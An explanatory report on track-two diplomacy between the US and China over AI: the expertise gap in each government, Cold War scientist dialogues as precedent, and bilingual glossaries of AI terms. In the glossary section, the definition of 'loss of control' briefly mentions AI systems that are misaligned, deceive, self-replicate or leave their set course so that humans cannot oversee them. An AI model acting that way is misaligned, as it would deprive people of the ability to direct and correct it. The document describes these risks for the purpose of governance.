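# Track-two diplomacy in AI governance: how intermediaries connect researchers and officials

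## Unofficial diplomacy and why governments use it for AI

Track-two diplomacy is unofficial discussion between people from different countries who do not represent their governments but hope to inform their governments' decisions. In AI governance, the participants are mostly academics, former officials and think-tank researchers, with fewer engineers and company staff. They try to establish which risks from advanced AI worry both sides, what rival states might do about them together, and what wording officials could accept. The practice predates advanced AI by decades, but it is especially useful to governments in this field because most of the people who understand frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, work outside government.

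Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that companies, universities and specialised safety communities have the knowledge, while government has the authority to make policy and manage national crises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the coming US–China talks, had used the phrase earlier that summer for a gap within each government, between the bodies that can test a model and the bodies that can give orders about it. The two gaps compound each other, because a ministry with no testers of its own depends on outsiders and also has trouble judging which of them to believe.

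### Who holds what in Washington and Beijing

According to Asia Society, many agencies in each of two capitals have some authority over AI, but none has everything it would need to negotiate about it.

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models | Power to license a model or stop its release; its agreements with the labs are voluntary |
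| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified cyber expertise and bureaucratic weight | An easy place at early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
| US Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy from the White House | A mandate centred on evaluating models |
| US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk since April 2024 | Comparable experience with other AI risks |
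| US Treasury | The president's mandate for the trade negotiations out of which the AI talks grew | A large staff for the task, or much history in AI policy |
| US State Department | Responsibility for arms control and strategic stability | A framework that suits commercial products |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Control of online content, algorithms and data; clearance of generative AI services | A specialism in frontier risk |
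| China's National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and computing infrastructure | Technical depth, or a focus on model safety |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | A seat at international AI talks | Technical capacity, and the rank and budget to direct other agencies |
| China's public security and state security ministries | Enforcement and intelligence | Established links with the institutes that test models |
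| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of the institutions most engaged on frontier risk | The status of an agency; the network itself tests no models, though some members do |

Other bodies are also involved, including the industry and science ministries and the military in China, and the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office in the United States.

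The American arrangement has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, over his earlier work at Anthropic. In June an executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). CAISI's staff, who know most about testing models, therefore do not run the new access scheme.

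Asia Society and Xiao disagree about how much of the diplomatic difficulty comes from the gap. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental, but treats weak bureaucratic capacity as perhaps the more immediate constraint and blames it for the end of the official channel that opened in Geneva in 2024. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are "less technical than political", since expert meetings already cover many of the technical questions. The disagreement matters to anyone running an unofficial dialogue, because good briefings can help a ministry that has no testers but can do very little about new sanctions imposed just before the delegations meet.

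There is also a gap between the countries. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international summits that both attended. An intermediary, a person or organisation outside government, can carry knowledge from researchers to their own country's officials or between experts in rival states. Most track-two dialogues on AI attempt both, but a participant who is good at one may be no use at the other.

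### The tracks

Track one means official talks between people with authority to speak for their governments. Track two means unofficial talks between people from different countries who lack that authority and aim to inform official policy.

The idea of track two first appeared in print in the winter of 1981–82, in Davidson and Montville's *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), which discussed what Americans and Soviets might usefully talk about, including strategic arms limits. *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville's 2006 retrospective, quotes their definition of it as unofficial, unstructured contact that is "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis" and assumes that people respond to good will and reasonableness. By 1987 Montville was more cautious, describing track two as "in no way a substitute" for official relations. It was meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions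 out of public view, without the demands of formal bargaining, and by shaping opinion at home so that they could more safely take risks for peace.

The later version fits AI better. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the margins of a UN conference, former US official David Edelman says the dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Participants welcome good will but do not rely on it. The AI dialogues also put little emphasis on the public side of Montville's scheme and are mostly meetings of experts, aimed at officials.

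Track 1.5 covers unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part. Xu and Sun's 2024 commentary, *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, defines it by its mix of government officials and non-governmental experts. By convention, the officials usually attend in a personal capacity, so that they can listen and react without committing their ministries. This convention can be weak in practice, because it is hard to regard an agency's representative as a private individual. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, for example, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI on its agenda. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026), which drew on the state broadcaster CCTV, lists representatives of Chinese government agencies and local authorities alongside think tanks, with the Asia Society among the American participants. The television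 coverage also shows that an unofficial meeting need not be secret.

A dialogue can also change tracks. According to Montville, the contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended as full track-one diplomacy, with a handshake on the White House lawn. The labels therefore describe a particular meeting at the time it takes place, and the same people may be on a different track a year later.

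### Deniability and non-attribution

Governments can disown whatever an unofficial dialogue produces. Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue over seven years, describes this in the Brookings podcast as a main attraction of track two, because experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes".

Suppose that American and Chinese experts agree on a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, an idea that Xiao has suggested. Each group shares the list with officials at home, who can bring it to formal talks as a government proposal or drop it. If a newspaper reports on the list, both governments can truthfully say that nobody with authority offered anything. Each government learns something about what the other might accept without having to make the first concession in public.

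Nothing the experts agree on binds anyone, so a ministry can ignore even a good idea. Deniability also weakens as participants get closer to power. If a delegation is plainly speaking for its foreign ministry, the other side will treat each remark as an official signal and won't believe a later denial. Experts with no connection to the ministry can credibly deny speaking for it, but they probably won't need to, because no official was listening.

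Edelman also argues that serving officials don't have time to sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write "50-page studies" of every question, so they rely on outsiders for that work. This is plausible, though Edelman has himself spent years on such a dialogue. His interviewer and colleague Ryan Hass, also a former official, says he has heard scepticism about track two both in government and since leaving it. Edelman says track two can never have more access than track one, but he hopes it supplies better ideas than officials would otherwise have.

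Non-attribution protects individuals. Under the Chatham House Rule, the most common version, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of policy discussions, met under this rule on 23 July 2026. Like other such summaries, the one published by Tanner and colleagues doesn't name speakers. It reports that "several" participants thought the UN's new AI dialogue had gone fairly well, while "others" found it abstract. Readers cannot tell whether a minister's adviser or a graduate student held either view. This anonymity makes it easier to speak candidly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to trace an idea from the meeting to a later policy.

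The rule also does not cover every risk that participants run. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to join good-faith technical discussions without worrying that doing so will make future travel or academic exchange harder. A promise of confidentiality among participants does not bind visa officers. Xiao proposes meeting on a virtual platform or in a third country instead.

### Four hard cases

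A retired general who attends a dialogue and afterwards briefs former colleagues at the defence ministry is still doing track two. Former officials have always filled these meetings. Montville's leading examples include Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state who later took part in dialogues with Russians and Tajiks, and Susan Shirk, a former deputy assistant secretary who founded a six-country security dialogue in North East Asia. The briefing afterwards is the point of track two, since a process meant to assist leaders has to reach them. But if the ministry wrote the general's lines beforehand, the general is an envoy without a title and the meeting is a back channel between governments. The difference lies in the instructions given before the trip, which outsiders seldom see.

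An American counterpart could reasonably wonder whether a scholar at a Chinese state university is really unofficial. Tsinghua is a public institution, and Asia Society reports that China's foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including a Tsinghua institute whose founding dean, Xue Lan, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister. Such a scholar still meets the definition of unofficial, because a state salary does not confer authority to speak for the state. There is also some evidence of independent judgement. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Beijing had yet to set out publicly a clear agenda for the official AI talks and had so left much of the agenda to Washington, which is not the foreign ministry's position. Still, such close ties to government probably make a scholar both more useful as a conduit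 and less free as a critic.

A company's policy chief doesn't represent a government, so a meeting of policy chiefs without officials is track two. Xu and Sun found in 2024 that most participants in recent track-two dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with very few technical or industry people, and including policy chiefs helps address that gap. But their companies have a stake in the outcome because they will have to follow whatever rules emerge. The policy chiefs also may not be the experts, because the deepest knowledge sits with small technical teams inside the labs. Companies take part in track-one meetings too. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms, which was track one because the presidents and prime ministers were there in their official roles.

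The last example is the UN group of governmental experts, a small body that studies a security problem and looks for common ground. Edelman, who served for years in one on cybersecurity, directly compares it to track two in the Brookings podcast, because governments can use some of the results or walk away. The comparison is partly right, but states nominate the experts, and the General Assembly commissions the group and receives its report, so the process is official and belongs with track one. Deniability is therefore not enough to make a process track two, because the participants must also lack a government mandate.

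### The official processes that intermediaries try to reach

Some of these processes have a formal way for outsiders to contribute. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Talks between two national delegations have no equivalent, so unofficial channels matter more there.

- 2023 onwards: governments hold a series of AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, then in Seoul in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.
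- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva, as Xu and Sun record.
- May 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to start a new official dialogue on AI, after what Xiao counts as more than two years without one.
- July 2026: the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its first report to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which is open to all 193 member states and meets next in New York in May 2027.
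- September 2026: Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead a first AI discussion within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next round due in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), report.
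- 19 November 2026: the two presidents meet in Shenzhen and agree, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

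## The nuclear precedent: scientists between Washington and Moscow

People who run unofficial dialogues on AI often cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons in private and some of their ideas later appeared in treaties. Historians have good evidence that the scientists met and that at least a few changed their minds. They know much less about whether the meetings changed what governments did, partly because few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received.

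### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was far larger than its designers expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto urging scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), they came as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. They wanted to influence those governments, open a channel between scientists and educate the public. By 1962 the annual conference drew 175 people, who talked in private and published a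 statement afterwards.

The hard technical question about a test ban was how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow refused, as von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*. In 1962 Pugwash scientists suggested that sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", could do part of the inspectors' work. The governments avoided the detection problem in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited every kind of nuclear test except underground ones.

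The governments had also been dealing with each other directly for years. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, the Soviet Union offered in March 1958 to stop nuclear testing if Britain and the United States did the same. A moratorium followed and lasted until 1961. Because official talks were under way and the public was alarmed about fallout, it is hard to isolate any effect Pugwash had.

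British Pugwash (2025) describes the conferences as "widely credited" with laying the foundations of the treaty, but an organisation's account of its own achievements is weak evidence. A Soviet report from September 1972 has a similar weakness. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted it for the Academy of Sciences and was trying to justify continued government support, as Evangelista points out in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*. The report covered the movement's first 15 years. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

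Testimony from the negotiators is more useful. Rubinson (2019) surveyed the historical research for a philanthropic funder in *Pugwash literature review*. The funder's summary, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the later missile-defence treaty directly credited the Pugwash conferences. Even so, a negotiator can sincerely credit a meeting without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

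### The missile-defence argument

Historians have most closely studied anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which destroy incoming nuclear missiles before they land. By the early 1960s many American scientists thought such defences dangerous. A country facing a good defence could respond most cheaply by building enough warheads to overwhelm it. Each side would also have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might stop a damaged enemy's weaker retaliation.

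The physicist Frank von Hippel, who joined later talks, described the early conversations in *Physics Today* in 1989. He wrote that in 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that ABMs would fail against a determined adversary and would stimulate an arms race, and that they proposed a treaty to limit them. The Soviet side included Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, a leading fusion physicist. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It allowed each country two defensive sites, which they cut to one in 1974, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

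To credit the scientists with the treaty, one has to accept a chain of four claims. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests each of them, working mostly from Evangelista's research:

1. American scientists decided that ABMs were destabilising. They did, but they reached this view at home, so the case gives no support to the idea that dialogues generate new policies.
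2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists. The evidence is good for at least one, the head of the Soviet delegation, who was apparently very sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after put the change down to informal meetings in between.
3. Those scientists passed the argument to Soviet leaders. They certainly had the connections, including to Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, but there is very little evidence of any direct appeal.
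4. Leaders accepted limits because of what the scientists told them. This is the weakest link.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, which weakens the fourth claim. They wanted an arms-control success, and they could hear the case against ABMs from American officials. They may also have concluded that the technology didn't work, in which case they gave up almost nothing. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that there was still enough optimism about ABMs in Moscow for the scientists' argument to matter a great deal.

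Rani nevertheless calls the case "a big win" for track two, which readers of the study questioned. A doctoral researcher working on arms-control agreements pointed out that the treaty had also needed official negotiations and a back channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Rani replied that Pugwash had not been necessary for the treaty, though it probably made Soviet negotiators much keener on extensive limits. She also chose the case because it looked like a success, so it shows what unofficial talks can do at their best but is a poor guide to the typical dialogue. Statistical studies try to cover ordinary cases, but they have their own problems.

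### How the ideas travelled: Adler and Evangelista

The argument against ABMs may have originated outside Pugwash. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced it to a network of American physicists, economists and strategists, many of whom advised the government or worked at RAND, a research institute close to the air force. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) calls this network an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about causes. A seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960 shows the network's reach. Thomas Schelling, Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner all took part, and Bundy and Wiesner were soon working in President Kennedy's White House.

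In Adler's account, leaders relied on experts' models of how a nuclear war might begin because no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. The American government then chose the arms controllers' ideas as its basis for negotiating with Moscow, the ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty. Washington's choice was political, since the arms controllers had intellectual and bureaucratic rivals. They were also divided into factions that agreed on just enough to work together.

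*Unarmed forces* (Evangelista, 1999) examines the Soviet side, using interviews with Russian and Western participants and Russian archives, including those of the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet scientists did not at first accept that each side was safer if the other could retaliate, and American scientists had to work hard to persuade them. Evangelista thinks that the Soviet scientists who were persuaded were unusually well placed to influence their leadership, because it respected scientists and gave them privileged access. American scientists had to compete for attention with many other groups.

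The two studies are largely compatible, but they differ on how much track two mattered. Adler's account implies that Washington had already adopted the idea and was going to bring it to the official talks anyway, in which case Soviet leaders would eventually have encountered it without Pugwash. Evangelista gives the private meetings more weight, because a Soviet leader had better reason to believe a Soviet physicist than an American negotiator.

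Other historians are more cautious. Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash "arguably" affected the climate of opinion and "may have" influenced policy directly. They point out that many relevant records remain classified, and that in 2018 Evangelista's study was still the only in-depth one to place the Soviet group in international politics. Much of what later writers repeat about Moscow therefore comes from one scholar's work in incomplete archives. Some recent scholarship also argues that many US nuclear policymakers never accepted parity with the Soviet Union and kept seeking an advantage. If so, the arms controllers had not fully won the argument even in Washington.

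### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1986 seismic agreement is the best documented of the three cases. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. Ronald Reagan refused to do the same, citing doubts about verification. The technical question was therefore whether instruments inside a country could detect secret tests reliably enough to verify compliance with a ban.

At a conference in Copenhagen that October, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had been a friend of Gorbachev since their student days. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a similar scheme for both countries. The two sides met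 in Moscow in May 1986 and signed an agreement to set up three stations around each country's principal test site. The purpose, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or a ban.

Velikhov still had to win over his own government. The Soviet military strongly opposed the experiment, and to satisfy the generals, Velikhov and Cochran agreed that the monitors would be switched off if Soviet testing resumed. Hoffman (2010) published the agreement and the party's formal permission in *The Glasnost tours*, drawing on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. The permission is dated 9 July 1986, the day the American team began setting up its first station.

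The stations had to be switched off during nuclear tests, so they would not record the explosions they were meant to detect. In September 1987 the scientists instead set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the instruments were.

On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet moratorium continued. The Reagan administration kept testing despite the vote, and American tests continued until 1992, when Congress ordered an end to them by October 1996 if other countries stopped too. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It has 178 ratifications but is not in force, because the United States and eight other countries that must ratify it have not done so.

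Von Hippel and colleagues see the stations as the start of this sequence. They were participants writing an appreciation of Velikhov shortly after his death, so their account is probably somewhat generous. The early steps are well documented in the Katayev papers, which show how the Americans got in, and in the Congressional Record, which shows that the seismogram was put before the House. The later steps are less certain, because by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Congress might have ended testing even without knowing about Semipalatinsk.

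Velikhov's connections did not always work, either. On 7 February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. Central Committee staff objected that visitors would see how old the equipment was, and the party turned him down within five days. Velikhov finally took a group there in July 1989. Von Hippel, who was among them, thought the laser was "sort of a relic".

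### Propaganda and state control

The Soviet government wanted publicity from these projects as well as arms control. In the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) that let the seismologists in, the Central Committee also told its propaganda department to run an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and to show a monitoring station on television. In Pugwash's early years, Moscow had hoped the conferences would spread its message and had tried, with mixed success, to dictate what Soviet delegates did there. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained that these delegates behaved like functionaries of a bureaucratic machine.

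Other governments interfered too. China kept its delegation under political control. Some American participants stayed in close touch with the White House, which helped their standing with foreign counterparts. Evangelista and colleagues record that in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms-control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

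Critics in the United States called Pugwash a communist front, and some historians have since described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Eaton's friendship with Nikita Khrushchev and acceptance of the Lenin Peace Prize made the accusation easier to make, and the organisers broke with him in Pugwash's third year. Kraft and colleagues accept that the Soviet bloc tried to influence Western debates about peace, but find the effect on policy "far from clear".

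Soviet surveillance of delegates probably also helped ideas spread, because officials learned from it what the delegates were discussing. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against it. Their disagreement came to the attention of political leaders. Without monitoring, the delegates would have been freer but might have had less effect.

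### How far the analogy holds for AI

Rani's supervisor on the study saw "clear parallels" between the ABM Treaty and military AI. The comparison depends on four conditions that held, or mostly held, in the nuclear cases: a small expert community, state control of the technology, a quantity that both sides could measure, and leaders who already wanted restraint.

When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security, so one conference could create relationships that lasted for decades. AI researchers in China and the United States already read each other's papers, and many have studied or worked together, so an additional meeting should achieve less. Evangelista makes the same point about Chinese and American arms-control scientists, whose contacts are so much more extensive that they are "not so 'special'". The AI community that matters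 is still small, because only people at a few companies know how the most capable models behave before release. However, Xu and Sun found in 2024 that few technical people attended the AI dialogues. Unlike Pugwash, which brought physicists together, many AI dialogues bring together people whom technical experts have briefed.

Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so once Velikhov had persuaded Gorbachev, the seismometers could go in. Persuading an American official about AI achieves less, because private companies own the models and CAISI cannot stop a release. Beijing has more formal control than Washington, but Evangelista, writing about nuclear weapons, asks whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders at all, and whether those leaders could act on scientific advice if the security establishment objected. Both questions apply equally to AI.

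Private ownership does have one advantage. NRDC, a private body, could make an agreement that the Reagan administration would not, and the Nevada stations were planned for land the government did not own. An AI company could similarly let foreign researchers test a model or a safety method, but it would need a reason to take the commercial risk, and its government could still forbid the exchange.

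The analogy is weakest on measurement. A seismometer can record a nuclear explosion from a couple of hundred kilometres away, and ABM sites are large and fixed. Negotiators could therefore agree on numerical limits, such as two sites per country or 150 kilotons per test. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, and analysts can estimate its power use, but neither shows what the chips are calculating. Better methods also get more capability out of the same compute, so any fixed limit becomes less meaningful each year.

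An advocate of AI dialogues could answer that verification also looked like a serious obstacle in 1985, until scientists went to Kazakhstan and tried it. Joint experiments on AI might change opinions in the same way, although seismology was a mature science by then and AI model testing is not. A better answer is that some agreements need little or no measurement. The two superpowers set up their hotline in 1963 without counting anything, and the new US–China channel for AI incidents is similar. The Shenzhen understanding about keeping humans in military decisions is a harder case because an outsider would struggle to detect a violation.

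Brezhnev wanted an arms-control success before the ABM talks, and Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing before any American seismologist arrived. Evangelista adds that the superpowers had reached rough parity, that the arms race strained the Soviet economy, which was smaller than the American one, and that Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War. China's economy, by contrast, is strong, and disputes over trade, the South China Sea or human rights could disrupt its cooperation with Washington. The agreements between Trump and Xi are evidence that both leaders want to avoid accidents, but not that they want to limit AI.

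Scientists can be useful even if leaders must already want restraint. Rani argues that respected scientists gave leaders an additional reason to choose the ABM Treaty, a policy they were already inclined to favour. The seismic project is stronger evidence that scientists matter, because Reagan did not want a test ban and the scientists took their case to Congress, where many members did. Von Hippel (2025) argues in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and cites the 1963 test ban as one example. The main AI dialogues have made little use of legislatures or the public.

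## Translation: from technical terms to words that states can agree on

American and Soviet negotiators could put numbers in a treaty, such as a limit of two missile-defence sites per country. Negotiators on AI have few such numbers, so they depend more on words like "autonomous", "safe" and "under human control". Translation here means turning a technical finding or term into wording that officials of different states understand the same way and can act on. It involves three tasks: matching words across languages, matching concepts across professions, and turning a finding into an obligation that a state could accept.

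The most familiar problem is translating between languages. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, later joined a track-two dialogue with Chinese experts. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, he recalls that where Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform". Descriptions of Chinese weapons need similar care. Brookings (2020) distinguishes weapons that Chinese sources call autonomous, "intelligentized" or merely unmanned, and "intelligentized" has no everyday English equivalent.

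People who share a language can still misunderstand each other if they have different jobs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, explains chips and AI to lawmakers in plain English in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). But even terms that look plain can be misunderstood. AI safety researchers generally use "existential risk" for human extinction or something equally final. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), an American list written for talks with China, applies the term to any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of global infrastructure or the livable environment unusable. An official who relied on the Brookings definition would think the researchers were warning about something milder.

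A glossary also helps little when the two delegations have different jobs. Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024 and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

Writing an obligation is harder still. A finding only describes what happened in an experiment, so drafters have to add who must do what and, preferably, how others could tell whether they had done it. Even an accurate translation can fail because one government does not want to be bound.

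### Two glossaries instead of one

The best-known work on terms comes from the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions and that this limited how precisely they could understand each other, a speaker recalled at a public event (Brookings, 2025, transcript). In response, the American experts wrote one list and the Chinese experts wrote another.

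Each list is meant to show what one side means by a word. A joint list would have required compromises between the two governments' positions, which unofficial experts have no authority to make. It would probably also have hidden the disagreements that the exercise was supposed to bring out. Officials from friendly governments can write a single list, as a working group under the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council did with the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. For the second edition, the group took public comments, added 13 terms and amended 24.

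Washington and Beijing also had a precedent in their dialogue about nuclear terms. At a Tsinghua seminar, Li Chijiang, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, urged the two countries to build on that dialogue's success, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security*.

The American experts drew on government publications where they could, especially the Pentagon's. They borrowed some definitions from outside researchers, including the one for "meaningful human control", and wrote the rest themselves. The Chinese experts drew on a military dictionary, an encyclopaedia, national technical standards and a government working paper. The 14 members of the Chinese working group, listed in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), include two academics from the National University of Defense Technology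 and two retired senior colonels. The American definitions carry no official authority, and Brookings warns that government policy will supersede them. Still, both lists are closer to official thinking than university projects normally are.

The first American list appeared on 30 August 2024 and dealt mainly with weapons, command and the relationship between people and machines. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine American definitions, published that March, include catastrophic risk, unintentional escalation and strategic stability. The latest American version, of 20 January 2026, added only "loss of control". The corresponding Chinese entry, by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, is much longer and appears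 in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that can choose and attack targets with no more human action after someone switches it on. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. | No single definition. States should ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, have no human control during the whole mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human prediction. Acceptable weapons are highly autonomous but always remain under human control and allow intervention at any time. |
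| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have the training to control it. | Not an official military term. Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target, aiming, and just before the strike, and do not rely only on the judgement of sensors or the weapon. |
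| Loss of control | Humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from the intended ones, and a capability for deception, self-improvement or self-replication. | A system fails to operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives", or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Examples are an AI agent that leaves its set course with unpredictable physical results, and extremists who use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. |

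A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, but that an operator can call back, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese scheme it can't be an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because somebody can stop it. If the two governments signed a ban on autonomous weapons and each used its own definition, the United States would give up this drone while China might keep it.

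The Chinese category of unacceptable weapons is also very narrow if a weapon must have all five features, which is the natural reading. A manufacturer could then escape a ban by fitting an off switch. A drone that lacked an off switch but never learned anything new would be neither unacceptable nor acceptable. This wording comes from a 2022 paper in which the Chinese government also argued that general bans could damage countries' legitimate defence, so it is partly a negotiating position. The American definition comes from a Pentagon directive on the department's own weapons and isn't a proposal for a ban. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" on this subject until they put their definitions on paper.

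By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The entries on human control show that both governments could sincerely say a human took part but mean different things. An officer who approves every strike within two seconds, knowing nothing about the target, satisfies the Chinese text, which requires human confirmation at each critical point, but fails the American test, which requires an informed decision. A commander who studies an area carefully and then releases a weapon to choose among the enemy vehicles there could pass the American test but fail the Chinese one.

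The meaning of "loss of control" matters for the new channel for AI incidents. If a chatbot gave a terrorist group instructions for a nerve agent, under Li's entry this would count as a loss of control over weapons knowledge. Americans would normally call it misuse, since the chatbot did what its user asked. The first half of the Chinese definition is broad enough that it could also include an ordinary malfunction. The Chinese abbreviation for the weapons covered also differs from the usual American one, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), by including missiles instead of radiological weapons.

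Li also draws on legal training elsewhere in the entry. International lawyers have two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips the group and helps plan its military actions, and "effective control" if it gave direct orders for a particular act. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy to an AI system, as a way of deciding who answers for its actions. The American entry, which lists causes as an engineer would, does not address that question.

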